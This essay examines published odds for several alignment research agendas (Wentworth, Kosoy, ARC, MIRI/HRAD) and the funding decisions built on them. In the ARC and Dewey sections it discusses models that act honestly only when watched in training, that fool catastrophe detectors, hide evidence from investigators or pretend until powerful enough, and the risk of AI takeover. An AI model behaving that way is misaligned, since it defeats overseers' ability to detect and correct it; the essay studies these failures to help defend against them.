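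Wentworth's estimate of the remaining time depended on whether the reasoning models of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, would lead to AI that could improve itself. He guessed that they would not, in which case he expected about ten years, with a slump in AI likely within a year or so. If they did, he expected only two or three years. No slump had come by October 2026, which by his reasoning is some evidence for the shorter estimate, although AI could also have kept advancing without being close to improving itself. A reader of the 2025 update suggested such a middle case, with about five years left.

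Wentworth and Lorell give no new odds in their 2025 update. They call natural latents arguably the only rigorous foothold on the problem so far, and they were looking for the next one without knowing what it would be. In 2021, Wentworth allowed five years for the transition, and that time is almost up. He thought he would have a workable set of methods by then, even if nobody else adopted them, but the update does not describe one.

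Some readers doubted that Wentworth was as close to finishing as he had claimed. One could not see much progress relative to that claim and accused him of jumping from a few examples to a general theory, though this critic still ranked him among the best philosophers of alignment. Another guessed that thousands of people in history had added as much to our understanding of concepts, so it would be surprising if this line of work were about to complete it. Both objected more to Wentworth's estimate of how close he was than to his choice of problem.

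### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy worked in software engineering for more than 15 years and turned to alignment about five years before her interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* calls her approach "desiderata-first" because she wants to state precise conditions that would make any algorithm safe, then look for algorithms that provably meet them. Many other researchers start with an algorithm that might lead to general AI, then look for ways to make it safe. Kosoy's proofs have to deal with "traps", mistakes that can't be undone, because an AI can't learn to avoid catastrophes by trial and error.

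Infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alex Appel, removes an unrealistic assumption from these proofs. The usual guarantees for a Bayesian learner hold only if a correct description of the environment is among the hypotheses it considers. This assumption fails for a real AI, which is much smaller than the world it has to learn about and is itself part of that world. As Kosoy explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), infra-Bayesianism borrows from imprecise probability, a theory used mostly by decision theorists and economists.

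An ordinary hypothesis assigns one probability to each possible outcome. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is roughly a set of such assignments, and the learner prepares for the worst of them. If H is the set, U is how good the result is and π is a way of acting, the learner chooses π to maximize

min over p in H of E(U | π, p)

which is the expected value of the result under the least favourable member of the set.

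A learner might see a stream of digits in which every second digit follows a simple pattern and the others come from a process too complicated for it to model. An ordinary hypothesis has to give probabilities for all the digits, so every hypothesis the learner can consider is wrong. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify the pattern and leave the other digits open, so the learner can have guarantees about the part of the world it understands. The drawback is that the learner is cautious, acting as if everything it doesn't understand will turn out as badly as the hypothesis allows.

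People often confuse infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy's whole programme, as she complained in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). The programme aims at a complete theory of agents. By "complete" she means that people can use the theory for its intended purpose, as engineers use information theory to design communication systems. Important conjectures could still be unproven, as they are in computational complexity theory. This is an easier standard for M than it may sound, but it still requires a general theory of agents, which Kosoy thinks people need before they can be confident about which alignment proposals are promising.

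Kosoy has twice given something close to odds on timing. Comparing her outlook with Yudkowsky's, she wrote that it was "more likely than not" that there would be a pretty good theory of deep learning within a decade, and that she had a model of what a theory of rational agents would look like and a concrete path towards it. Later, discussing a forecast that left about two years for such work, she said no method was likely to reduce the danger noticeably in that time, but she thought it more likely than not that more than 15 years remained.

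Neither statement is an estimate of the chance that her agenda will solve alignment. A theory of deep learning is not a theory of agents, and having more than 15 years is only a condition for success. Even if two things are each more likely than not, it may be unlikely that both happen. For example, if two independent events each have a 60% chance, the chance of both is only 36%.

Her optimism therefore depends heavily on the deadline. She also doesn't usually see making today's language-model agents safer as a viable route to aligned AI. If developers have to adopt different algorithms to benefit from her theory, U becomes a serious obstacle even if she has the 15 years.

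Kosoy now leads research at an organization called CORAL, directs AI research at another called ALTER, and is writing a doctoral thesis on the same work at the Technion in Israel. She published results on infra-Bayesian versions of standard learning problems in 2024 and 2025. These results are steady mathematical progress, but she has not said what fraction of a complete theory they represent, so outsiders can't tell from them whether she is on schedule.

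### Demski, Garrabrant and Dovetail

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, both formerly of MIRI, do not appear to have published odds comparable to Wentworth's. Wentworth said in 2022 that he, Garrabrant and Paul Christiano had all come to work on roughly the same problem: how to identify the concepts a mind uses. Their convergence from different starting points is mildly encouraging, but Wentworth and Garrabrant had discussed the problem in person, so they did not reach it entirely independently. Demski has since written about condensation, another theory of concepts.

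Dovetail, a small group studying similar questions, makes a more modest claim. *Convergence of abstractions* describes this research and discusses finding an AI's representation of human values and building a system that aims at it. The group calls this "far from a sufficient plan" for safe superintelligence, but thinks something like it could be a key stage in a longer programme. That view is compatible with very low odds that the theory alone will solve alignment.

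### Are the optimists simply the people who stayed?

People who think a research programme is hopeless rarely spend years on it. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 1,000 researchers consider an approach whose true chance of success is 10%. Some guess too low and others too high, and 20 put the chance above 50%. If only those 20 work on it, everyone in the field will report better-than-even odds. Their agreement wouldn't be evidence that they were right, because the researchers who gave it lower odds would have chosen other work.

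The number of people who join a research approach may reveal more about its support than what they say after joining. By that measure, support for Wentworth's approach looks thin. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the topic full-time. But scarce funding and the mathematics the work demands also keep numbers low, so I would not treat the figure as a measure of how likely researchers think the theory is to succeed.

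Selection continues after people join the field. Those who lose enough confidence tend to leave, or their employers stop paying for the work, as MIRI did in 2024. The people still doing agent foundations in 2026 are there partly because they lost less confidence than others did.

Selection explains Wentworth's original figure better than his later one. By 2024 he had publicly committed to the plan and had good reason to defend it, yet he lowered his estimate and described a failed project in detail. I would therefore give more weight to his "below 50%", though it is vague, than to his "better than 50/50".

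Wentworth's reasons for doing the work also partly answer the charge, although he did not offer them as an answer. He argued in 2021 that even partial progress on basic understanding was worth far more than extra effort on anything else. Someone who believes that does not need to exaggerate the odds of success to justify doing the work, and he did continue after his own estimate fell. For the same reason, other people can infer little from his continued work about how likely he thinks success is.

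Proponents can also point out that they know the work best. An outsider who gives infra-Bayesianism a low chance of success may never have followed the proofs, and one forum reader who wanted Yudkowsky's opinion of it observed that very few people seemed able to judge it. This makes selection bias hard to correct for, because nearly everyone with the relevant knowledge gained it by choosing to do the work.

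A useful product would let outsiders judge a theory without following its mathematics, though Wentworth's own purpose in building one is to learn from users how well the theory works in practice so that he can improve it. If natural latents are what he thinks they are, they should eventually lead to a fluid simulator good enough to make today's obsolete, and engineers could test the simulator without having any opinion about AI.

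## ARC's estimate of about one in ten

ARC judges its theory by a test that outsiders can check. Anyone can estimate how well a neural network performs by running it on many random inputs and averaging the results. ARC's methods must work from the network's weights and structure, and be at least as accurate as this sampling for the same amount of computation. They have passed this test for some networks with random weights and for trained networks with 10 and 32 parameters, but not for a trained network with 432.

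Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in summer 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he put the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at 10%. He also gave figures for some of the steps involved and for how much he expects the work to reduce the risk of takeover.

### How an explanation could make a model safer

One problem ARC worked on early was "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to report things it knows but does not show in its outputs. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* gives the example of a model that predicts camera footage to help prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model might predict normal-looking footage even though it knows on some level that the footage no longer shows what is happening. The visitor found the idea sensible as philosophy but had trouble turning it into experiments on current models.

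ARC's present plan starts from a weakness in how developers train models. They adjust a model to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly it does on the training examples. A model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training can have the same loss as an honest one, because the loss depends only on what the model does on those examples. Christiano hopes to tell such models apart in three steps:

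1. Find a mechanistic explanation of why the model does well in training.
2. Use the explanation to predict what the model will do on inputs unlike the training examples.
3. Build the prediction into the loss function, so that training penalizes the model for what it would do in those situations.

Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center describes a simple way to use such predictions. Developers build a "catastrophe detector" that labels each output of the main model as catastrophic or not. The detector might consist of several AI models that investigate carefully. Developers then search for the kinds of input most likely to cause a catastrophe, and train the main model to cause catastrophes less often on those inputs.

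This scheme needs an estimate of how often catastrophes happen, and random testing is hopeless if they are rare enough. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds on one input in a million. If an explanation of the model shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of all three is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Developers could estimate the three separate chances from about three million runs. Without the explanation, they would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see a single catastrophe.

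Neyman acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it. ARC hopes to deal with this separately, by detecting when an output looks good for an unusual reason.

### What makes an estimate mechanistic

Heuristic arguments are common in number theory. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. But mathematicians know how often primes occur among large numbers. If n being prime didn't affect whether n + 2 is prime, those frequencies would imply infinitely many pairs. The two aren't quite independent, since n + 2 is odd whenever n is, which makes it more likely to be prime. A better heuristic argument includes that fact and revises the estimate.

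The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants algorithms that reason about neural networks in this way, starting from simple assumptions and correcting them as they learn about the network's structure. In *A Mike's-Eye View*, written for ARC, Mike Winer says that a mechanistic method must never assume that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour.

Winer illustrates the rule with the share of whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion, that have an even number of prime factors. If someone checks 100 of them and finds that 60 do, a sampling method would estimate 60%. A mechanistic method might start at 50%, because there is no reason to favour even or odd, and treat each number as unrelated to the others. The 100 checks would then affect its estimate only for those 100 numbers, so its overall estimate would rise by roughly one part in a hundred million.

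That method would do badly if the true share were 60%. ARC argues that such a large departure from 50% could not be a coincidence, so it must have a reason, and an estimator given that reason as advice would get the right answer. Christiano says most mathematicians and physicists hold some form of this belief, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the "no coincidence principle".

The rule against generalizing from examples seems perverse for whole numbers, because sampling works so well on them. It makes more sense for a model that training has selected to look good on the examples people see. Such a model might behave well on those examples only because people see them, and a method that doesn't generalize from them avoids the mistake of expecting the same behavior elsewhere.

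### The test against sampling

If someone runs a network on N random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error of the average is the variance of the output divided by N. ARC conjectures that for every kind of network there is a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well with the same computation. It calls this the matching sampling principle. With ε² standing for 1/N, the estimator has to meet two conditions:

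- running time is at most proportional to (1/ε²) × the time of one run of the network
- average of (estimate − true value)² ≤ ε² × average variance of the output

The estimator receives an explanation of the network as advice. The explanation can be about as long as the network's weights and as incomprehensible to people, because an algorithm will read it. To stop the explanation from just containing the answer, ARC requires the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. In the version of the conjecture that matters in practice, a second algorithm must also find the explanation in about the time it takes to train the network.

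The conjecture is not yet fully mathematical, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". It is still a much clearer target than ARC had before. Neyman writes that ARC previously wanted mechanistic estimates but had no particular benchmark for deciding when its methods were good enough.

Matching sampling would not be enough to detect rare catastrophes. If a catastrophe happens once in a billion runs and the budget allows 10,000, the sample will almost certainly contain none, so an estimator that always answered zero would do just as well. ARC therefore needs to beat sampling by a wide margin on the cases that matter for safety. It expects an estimator that never does worse than sampling to do far better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones, though Neyman describes this as a hope.

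### Success on random networks

In 2025 ARC reported methods that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems. One problem was to estimate how much of a sphere lies on the chosen side of many random planes at once. The strongest result so far is for neural networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the average output of such a network without running any inputs through it. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next.

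Their method summarizes the neurons' activity with statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants describe how much the neurons vary and how they vary together, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes the cumulants, until it has the average of the output. Tracking higher orders takes more computation but usually gives a more accurate answer.

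For a network of fixed depth with n neurons in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², where ε is the required error. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε is small enough, so its advantage grows with the width of the network. The proof assumes that each neuron applies a polynomial to its input. Neurons in common networks apply other functions, but experiments with more common functions gave similar results.

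At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 on networks with two hidden layers, and by about 10 to 100 on networks with four. With eight layers, they started to do worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. Wu and colleagues expect wider networks to restore the advantage, but do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep networks.

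The method also did well on rare events, which are why ARC is interested in it. In one experiment it was given about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than about one in 5,700, but the mechanistic estimates had a typical error of under 30% for events 100 times rarer.

Training with these estimates has worked less well. Wu and colleagues used the mechanistic estimate of a small network's loss to train it to imitate a random network, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest the estimates may get worse as training makes the network less random.

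ARC began with random networks because it hopes to adapt its methods to each small change that training makes. It is also running a public contest, with a prize pool of at least $100,000, to improve its estimates for random networks. The contest began with networks of eight hidden layers, where ARC's own methods had started to perform poorly.

The result on random networks is an advance on a problem for which sampling was the obvious method. But a random network has learned nothing, so in ARC's formulation the explanation for this case can be empty. The result is evidence that good mechanistic estimators exist, but little evidence that anyone can find the explanations that estimators for trained networks would need.

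Earlier experiments on trained language models with one to four layers were less favourable. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, discusses them in *Low probability estimation*. ARC's methods, which used the models' internals, did better than naive sampling but worse than more sophisticated methods that only ran the models.

### Trained networks that ARC cannot explain

In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest. The smallest of these has 10 parameters and takes two numbers, a and b, so it only has to find the position of the smaller one.

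A version with hand-chosen weights shows how such a network can work. After the network reads both numbers, a and b, one neuron holds b − a if that is positive and zero otherwise, and another does the same for a − b. The network subtracts the second neuron's value from the first's to get its score for position one, which equals b − a. Its score for position two is a − b. If a is smaller, position one has the higher score, so the network correctly picks it.

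The trained version does almost the same thing, but when a and b are nearly equal it gives one of them slightly too much weight, by about one part in 2,048. It therefore makes mistakes only in near-ties. If each pair of numbers is a point on a plane, the mistakes fall in two thin wedges along the line a = b. The inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre, so the error rate is the share of a full circle that the wedges take up:

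error rate ≈ 1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000

The calculated rate is very close to the measured rate. Calculating it takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

ARC also has a stricter standard for deciding whether it fully understands a network. It adds up how surprising the result of each check in the explanation was, and compares the total with how much selection training had to apply to the weights. The total for this network is about 40 bits, as surprising as 40 coin tosses all landing heads. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of selection, so it is fairly comfortable claiming a full understanding.

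The explanation works by checking every region where the network behaves simply, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the network's depth. For a network with 32 parameters that reads three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks and roughly matched sampling. ARC says it more or less understands this network.

In a trained network that reads ten numbers and has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, ARC has worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. One, for example, stores the largest positive number so far, excluding the most recent number. ARC used the idea behind these neurons to build a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained network. But most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC could not work out, and it has no way to control the errors from its approximations. As a result,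 it still cannot estimate the trained network's accuracy from the weights as efficiently as by running it.

For most of the larger networks in the collection, ARC would consider such an estimate a major research breakthrough. Christiano wrote in the discussion of his essay that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. In a talk on 31 August, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described matching sampling on these networks as surprisingly difficult.

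One commenter on Christiano's essay claimed to have computed the 432-parameter network's accuracy exactly from its weights. The commenter has kept the code private, and ARC has not confirmed the result. An exact calculation would also have to use little enough compute to compete with sampling, which the claim does not establish.

These failures matter more than the networks' small size suggests. Training found the 432-parameter network automatically, but ARC's researchers have failed to explain it despite substantial effort. This is some evidence that explaining a network can be much harder than finding it. It isn't decisive, because the researchers worked largely by hand and ARC plans to automate the search for explanations, although that plan also has to work on models with trillions of parameters.

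### The two bets behind the 10%

Christiano says the plan rests on two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he considers "very likely". When billiard balls in a simulation unexpectedly gather on one side of the table, researchers eventually find out why, and he sees no reason for a neural network to be fundamentally different. Nobody can currently predict from GPT-5.6's weights how often it will solve a given type of maths problem, but he thinks this is only because the model is so much more complex than the billiard simulation.

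The other bet is that finding explanations for neural networks is tractable, which he puts at "less than 50-50". He argues that mathematicians have found thousands of phenomena by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. Developers find more complex phenomena by gradient descent, so perhaps gradient descent can also find the explanations. The history of mathematics is better evidence that people eventually explain what they find than that explaining takes about as much work as finding, since people often notice a pattern long before they understand it.

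One commenter called the plan a bet that P = NP, the widely doubted conjecture that computers can quickly solve any problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Christiano answered that the plan might well fail but had little to do with P = NP. Part of the difference is that ARC wants to explain only networks whose training it can watch, not every possible program.

ARC may need to study how a model is trained, as well as the finished model. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. If a model's workings could be hidden in its weights this way, studying the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore wants to record each structure as training adds it. But Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued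 failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

Besides tractable explanations, ARC's most ambitious goals require methods that work on real-world data and let researchers answer questions they could not answer by sampling. Real data is harder because nobody can write down the distribution of things people will ask a chatbot. ARC is willing to learn about the world by sampling, since the world has not been optimized to fool anyone, but would still analyse the model mechanistically. Winer says this now looks like a series of definite technical questions, but that ARC has spent very little time on them.

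Christiano does not break the 10% down further, but his figures limit how low ARC's chance of success can be if explanations are tractable to find. Suppose ARC can reach its goals only in that case. If the chance of tractability is below 50%, ARC's chance of success given tractability must be above 20%. For example, it would be 25% if the chance of tractability were 40%, and 50% if the chance of tractability were 20%. Given how little ARC has done on real data and how far it is from explaining small networks, even 25% before the deadline is a lot to expect.

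### From 10% to a 2% reduction in risk

Christiano expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce takeover risk by "a couple percent", for example from 20% to 19.6%. That is 0.4 percentage points, or 2% of the risk. He gives some of the steps towards this result as numbers and others only in words:

| Step | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| All computational phenomena have good explanations | "very likely" |
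| Finding explanations for neural networks is tractable | "less than 50-50" |
| ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time | about 10% |
| Existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI | 20–30% |
| How much success would cut takeover risk | "by a lot" |
| How much ARC's work now raises the chance of success | "significantly" |
| Total effect on takeover risk, including smaller benefits | "a couple percent" |

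If success removed all the risk and nobody but ARC could achieve it, a 10% chance of success would remove about 10% of the risk. Christiano's total is only a fifth of that, even though it includes the smaller benefits. The difference has to come from the two steps he describes as "by a lot" and "significantly". To illustrate with invented numbers, if success cut takeover risk by 40%, and half of ARC's successes would not have been achieved by anyone without its work now, the reduction would be 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 2%.

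Other combinations would fit equally well but have different implications. If success would remove nearly all the risk but other people would probably succeed anyway, ARC's main contribution is to make that happen sooner. If ARC is the only group likely to succeed but developers might not use its results, the obstacle is adoption. Christiano's essay does not show which combination he has in mind.

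He did not explicitly multiply by the 20–30% chance that existing methods break down, though it also looks like a step in the calculation. In the discussion, he defined a breakdown as the point where developers cannot get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. He noted that this probability is similar to his overall probability of takeover, but called the similarity "a bit coincidental" because either could happen without the other.

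ARC's theory would help most after a breakdown, and Christiano calls it the most promising single backup plan. He argues for doing the theory in advance because he expects that people would then have months or years, rather than decades, to find a new approach. He thinks a delay of four years is less likely than not. He also says that one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC is that people may be able to push existing methods much harder.

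One commenter thought the 20–30% estimate of takeover risk was far too optimistic, because they saw no technique in use on current models that had a real prospect of working on much more capable ones. If the risk is higher, a backup plan is worth more. If takeover risk were 60% and ARC's work still removed 2% of it, the reduction would be 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.4 at a risk of 20%. But ARC's work might remove less than 2%, since ARC could also have less time if the risk were that high.

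Christiano puts the chance of takeover at something like a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). That estimate applies only if people take few precautions, so it does not contradict an overall risk nearer 20%.

### Whether success would amount to alignment

The three conditions in Christiano's definition of ARC's goals are all about explaining and predicting models, and none provides a way to decide what a model ought to do. Winer lists "something to align to" as a separate ingredient of ARC's plan and considers it the most neglected part. He hopes for an AI that keeps users safe, helps them learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to their future judgement, without manipulating that judgement.

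One commenter on Christiano's essay argued that even a complete explanation of a model would leave open which parts of its computation matter for alignment. In the commenter's view, whether an AI is aligned with someone depends on what the person meant, the circumstances and the effects on other people, and none of these is inside the model. The commenter compared this to judging whether an employee acted as a manager intended, which requires knowing the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, and whether changed circumstances justified doing something else. An explanation of the employee's brain would not settle what the manager wanted.

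Christiano's answers to related questions suggest a partial reply. When someone asked how an explanation could reveal that a chess program was not trying to win, he said the word "trying" would never appear in the output. But if developers asked how likely the program was to win a particular game, the estimate would be lower in games where it was not trying, because the explanation has to capture whatever makes the program win.

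Similarly, developers could ask how likely an incident would be to look horribly wrong if they investigated it. The estimate should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, without anyone having to define "takeover" or find the model's goal inside it. If the model could hide the evidence, they could ask what an investigation would find after they shut down all the AI. Christiano thinks good answers to such questions would provide most of what people want, though he calls this "far from bulletproof".

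This reply is more convincing for preventing takeover than for full alignment. People can disagree about what a manager wanted and still agree that an AI should not seize control of its developer's computers. The commenter accepted that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance about specific properties, such as whether a system had concealed information or taken an irreversible step without permission. The objection therefore casts more doubt on whether ARC's success would solve alignment than on Christiano's estimate, which is for a reduction in takeover risk.

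A harder case is a model that deceives the investigators themselves. Christiano would like to refer to what causes people's observations, such as the diamond that produces a camera image, instead of to the observations. He has ideas about why this should be possible but calls them far from a complete story. For part of this problem, ARC proposes mechanistic anomaly detection, which would detect when a model got a good result for the wrong reason. Winer writes that nobody has turned that hope into a well-defined conjecture, and that it is mostly set aside for now.

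ARC also announced on its blog a series of posts in which David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, examined several obstacles to its agenda. The series predates most of the work on matching sampling. Since then, ARC has focused less on full understanding and more on matching sampling, which it generally considers easier. For safety, a good estimate of how often a model will cause a catastrophe could be enough, even if nobody fully understood the model. But matching sampling still requires ARC to handle trained networks, and it does not make the problem of deceived investigators any easier.

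### When a failure would show

Christiano thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6–12 months, or by about summer 2027. He did not say that failure was likely by then, or specify what would count as failure. ARC is prepared to abandon a method that does not scale as well as training, and the AlgZoo networks are an obvious early test.

A year without a clear failure would raise the estimate modestly. Suppose (the number is invented) that 40% of ARC's eventual failures would be obvious by summer 2027. If no failure had appeared by then, the chance of success should rise from 10% to about 16%, because out of 100 original cases, the 10 successes and 54 of the 90 failures would remain. The estimate would rise less if ARC could always put off a verdict by choosing an easier problem. Agreeing in advance on which networks ARC should be able to explain,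 and by when, would make the test more informative.

By autumn 2026, ARC's blog listed no research post newer than Winer's, so there was little new evidence. Meanwhile, the deadline may have moved closer. In an earlier interview with Patel, *Preventing an AI takeover*, Christiano gave a 15% chance of advanced AI by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. In his 2026 lectures, he expected progress to become much faster within a year or two as AI began to automate AI research. He warned that billions of AI agents better than the best people at almost everything could follow soon afterwards. ARC hopes to use the same progress to automate its own work.

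## Funders' estimates and the grants they led to

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended about $14.6 million in grants to MIRI between 2016 and 2020. Dewey explained in 2017 how he arrived at his 10% estimate for HRAD. The grants grew over the following years even though the funder stayed sceptical of the research, so their size is a poor guide to the chance of success.

### The 2016 review of MIRI

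Dewey's doubts grew partly out of Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI. Open Philanthropy found MIRI hard to evaluate because few people outside the organization had the background to judge its work, so it asked MIRI for five of its best papers or results from the previous 18 months. It asked for a selection that favoured newer staff because it wanted to know how much additional researchers would contribute. All five turned out to be about HRAD. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, and the other with how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own.

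Four technical advisers took part: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers, and the funder also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, especially how it would make advanced AI safer. MIRI thought the fifth result, logical induction, was more impressive than its older work, but had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed that result.

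The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. After talking to its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive.

Most of them also did not think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI, though some thought it could help. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036). The funder published no probabilities for these judgments and called its low opinion of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative".

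MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much more discussion. If that prediction was right, the reviews should hardly change anyone's estimate, because good and bad research would have received much the same response. This defence is weaker against Dewey's opinion, since he remained unconvinced after many conversations with MIRI's staff. A MIRI representative was surprised by how much Dewey and MIRI disagreed, given his background in alignment research, and admitted having answered his questions poorly until late in the process.

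An individual donor who had talked with MIRI's researchers over about three years called the comparison with a graduate student unfair. The donor argued that much of the value lay in stating the problems in technical terms, after which some are not hard to solve, and that it is easier to make quick progress in an established field than to lay the groundwork for a new one. The donor was not convinced that MIRI's agenda would solve AI safety, but was not convinced by any other agenda either, and gave to MIRI that year.

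Open Philanthropy had considered a grant of $1.5 million a year, probably for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. Because of its doubts about the research, it recommended $500,000 instead, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. It still recommended some funding because its assessment might be wrong and because MIRI's unusual approach added variety to a field with few researchers. Its other reasons were that MIRI had been among the first to describe the alignment problem in detail and that MIRI's senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review.

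*MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, from the end of 2016, lists two of the people responsible for this decision, Dewey and the grant's main investigator, Nick Beckstead, among those who had recently endorsed MIRI as a good place to donate. Both evidently thought a research programme could be worth funding even if it would probably not work.

### How Dewey reached 10%

Dewey's write-up contains four figures. He put question marks after the first and third, and he gave no formula connecting them.

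| Judgement | Dewey's figure |
|---|---|
| HRAD will apply to early advanced AI systems | 25% |
| A mature HRAD theory would significantly help, if researchers did relatively little other alignment work | about 20% |
| Other alignment research is more promising than HRAD | 75% |
| A mature HRAD theory would significantly help, allowing for that other research | about 10% |

The 25% reflects doubt about whether anyone could connect HRAD's descriptions of reasoning to a working system. Dewey knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms had helped people design an AI system or fix problems in one. The closest example was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that would need unlimited computing power, and it did not seem applicable to real systems. He also thought approximating HRAD's ideals might take too much computation, or lose the properties that made them attractive. A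 theorist might describe a neural network as an approximation of some ideal reasoner without learning anything useful about how the network could fail.

He said that evidence of HRAD applying to current AI would change his mind, because if it were going to apply to advanced AI, some of its early results should apply to current AI too, especially if the two were similar. In the discussion of his write-up, he suggested testing this on AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo has to estimate the outcome of calculations too long to carry out, which is a form of logical uncertainty, so perhaps HRAD could help explain how such a system might fail.

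Dewey's second doubt was that HRAD had few strong advocates among AI researchers. He accepted that MIRI's unusual style and its position outside academia explained some of this. MIRI's decision theory also had few advocates among philosophers, but he thought it was good philosophy, mainly because a few philosophers who had studied it seriously told him so. He had no comparable endorsements of HRAD from AI researchers. He also did not think the outside reviewers had misunderstood the papers, since most of their descriptions were thoughtful and accurate. Together, the two doubts brought his estimate to about 20%.

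Dewey then allowed for other alignment research, particularly what he called "learning to reason from humans". Developers would train an AI to reason in steps that people demonstrate or approve of, and the AI would check with people when it was unsure. He took much of this from Christiano, who argued that such a system would not need a perfect understanding of human values. An AI with only a vague idea of what people want could still guess that they would not approve of being killed. If it also knew to ask questions and not manipulate anyone, people could correct its remaining mistakes.

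Dewey also expected that if the lack of a theory caused serious problems, some of them would probably show up in earlier, weaker systems, and researchers could then turn to theory. He made an exception for systems that behave well until they are powerful enough to stop pretending. One commenter thought this was a strong possibility, even if AI advanced slowly. Dewey did not go above 75% because powerful systems might be much harder to align with learned rules of reasoning than with formal ones, parts of HRAD might prove necessary, and little work had been done on the question.

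The step from 20% to 10% is not a simple multiplication. If HRAD helped only in the 25% of cases where other research was not more promising, the result would be 5%. Dewey must have thought that it could still help in some of the other cases. For example, if its chance of helping were a third as high in those cases (an invented figure), the calculation would be

0.20 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3) = 0.10

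This 10% assumes that researchers bring HRAD to maturity. Someone who accepts his figure and gives a 30% chance (again invented) that HRAD matures in time should put the chance of both at 3%. The chance that HRAD solves alignment would be lower still.

Dewey was also reluctant to go much lower than 10% because he respected MIRI's researchers, and thought it would be wrong to put as little as 1% on their views being closer to the truth than his. Their optimism significantly raised his minimum estimate. Suppose (with invented numbers) that he gave MIRI a 10% chance of being right about HRAD, and that a mature theory would help in 70% of those cases. This alone would account for seven of his ten percentage points. His estimate therefore partly depends on MIRI's, and averaging the two would count some of MIRI's confidence twice. MIRI has since become much more pessimistic, but mainly about whether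 the theory can be finished in time, and Dewey had assumed that it would be.

A 10% chance was enough for Dewey to be "excited to support at least some HRAD work". Other AI researchers and funders were likely to neglect HRAD, so a funder's money would make more difference if HRAD turned out to matter. MIRI could also expand as soon as it had more money, while other safety research needed a lot of the funder's staff time. But Dewey expected most of the value of his grants to come from bringing more people into the field, and HRAD was much worse at that. He concluded that MIRI was about the right size to keep gathering evidence and give other researchers a chance to become advocates, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

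Part of his reasoning suggests a lower figure now. Much of the 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like the machine learning of 2017. That is less likely now, because today's leading systems are still large neural networks. How much the 25% should fall depends on how similar he would consider today's systems to the machine learning of 2017.

### Objections to Dewey's estimate

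Soares accepted most of Dewey's summary of MIRI's case, and much of the discussion was about how MIRI's work compared with other research. Wei Dai worried that Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had examined it. He thought it had received at most a tenth as much online discussion. People at MIRI had looked into it but hadn't written down their criticisms, so each critic might have found one tolerable problem without knowing how many the others had found.

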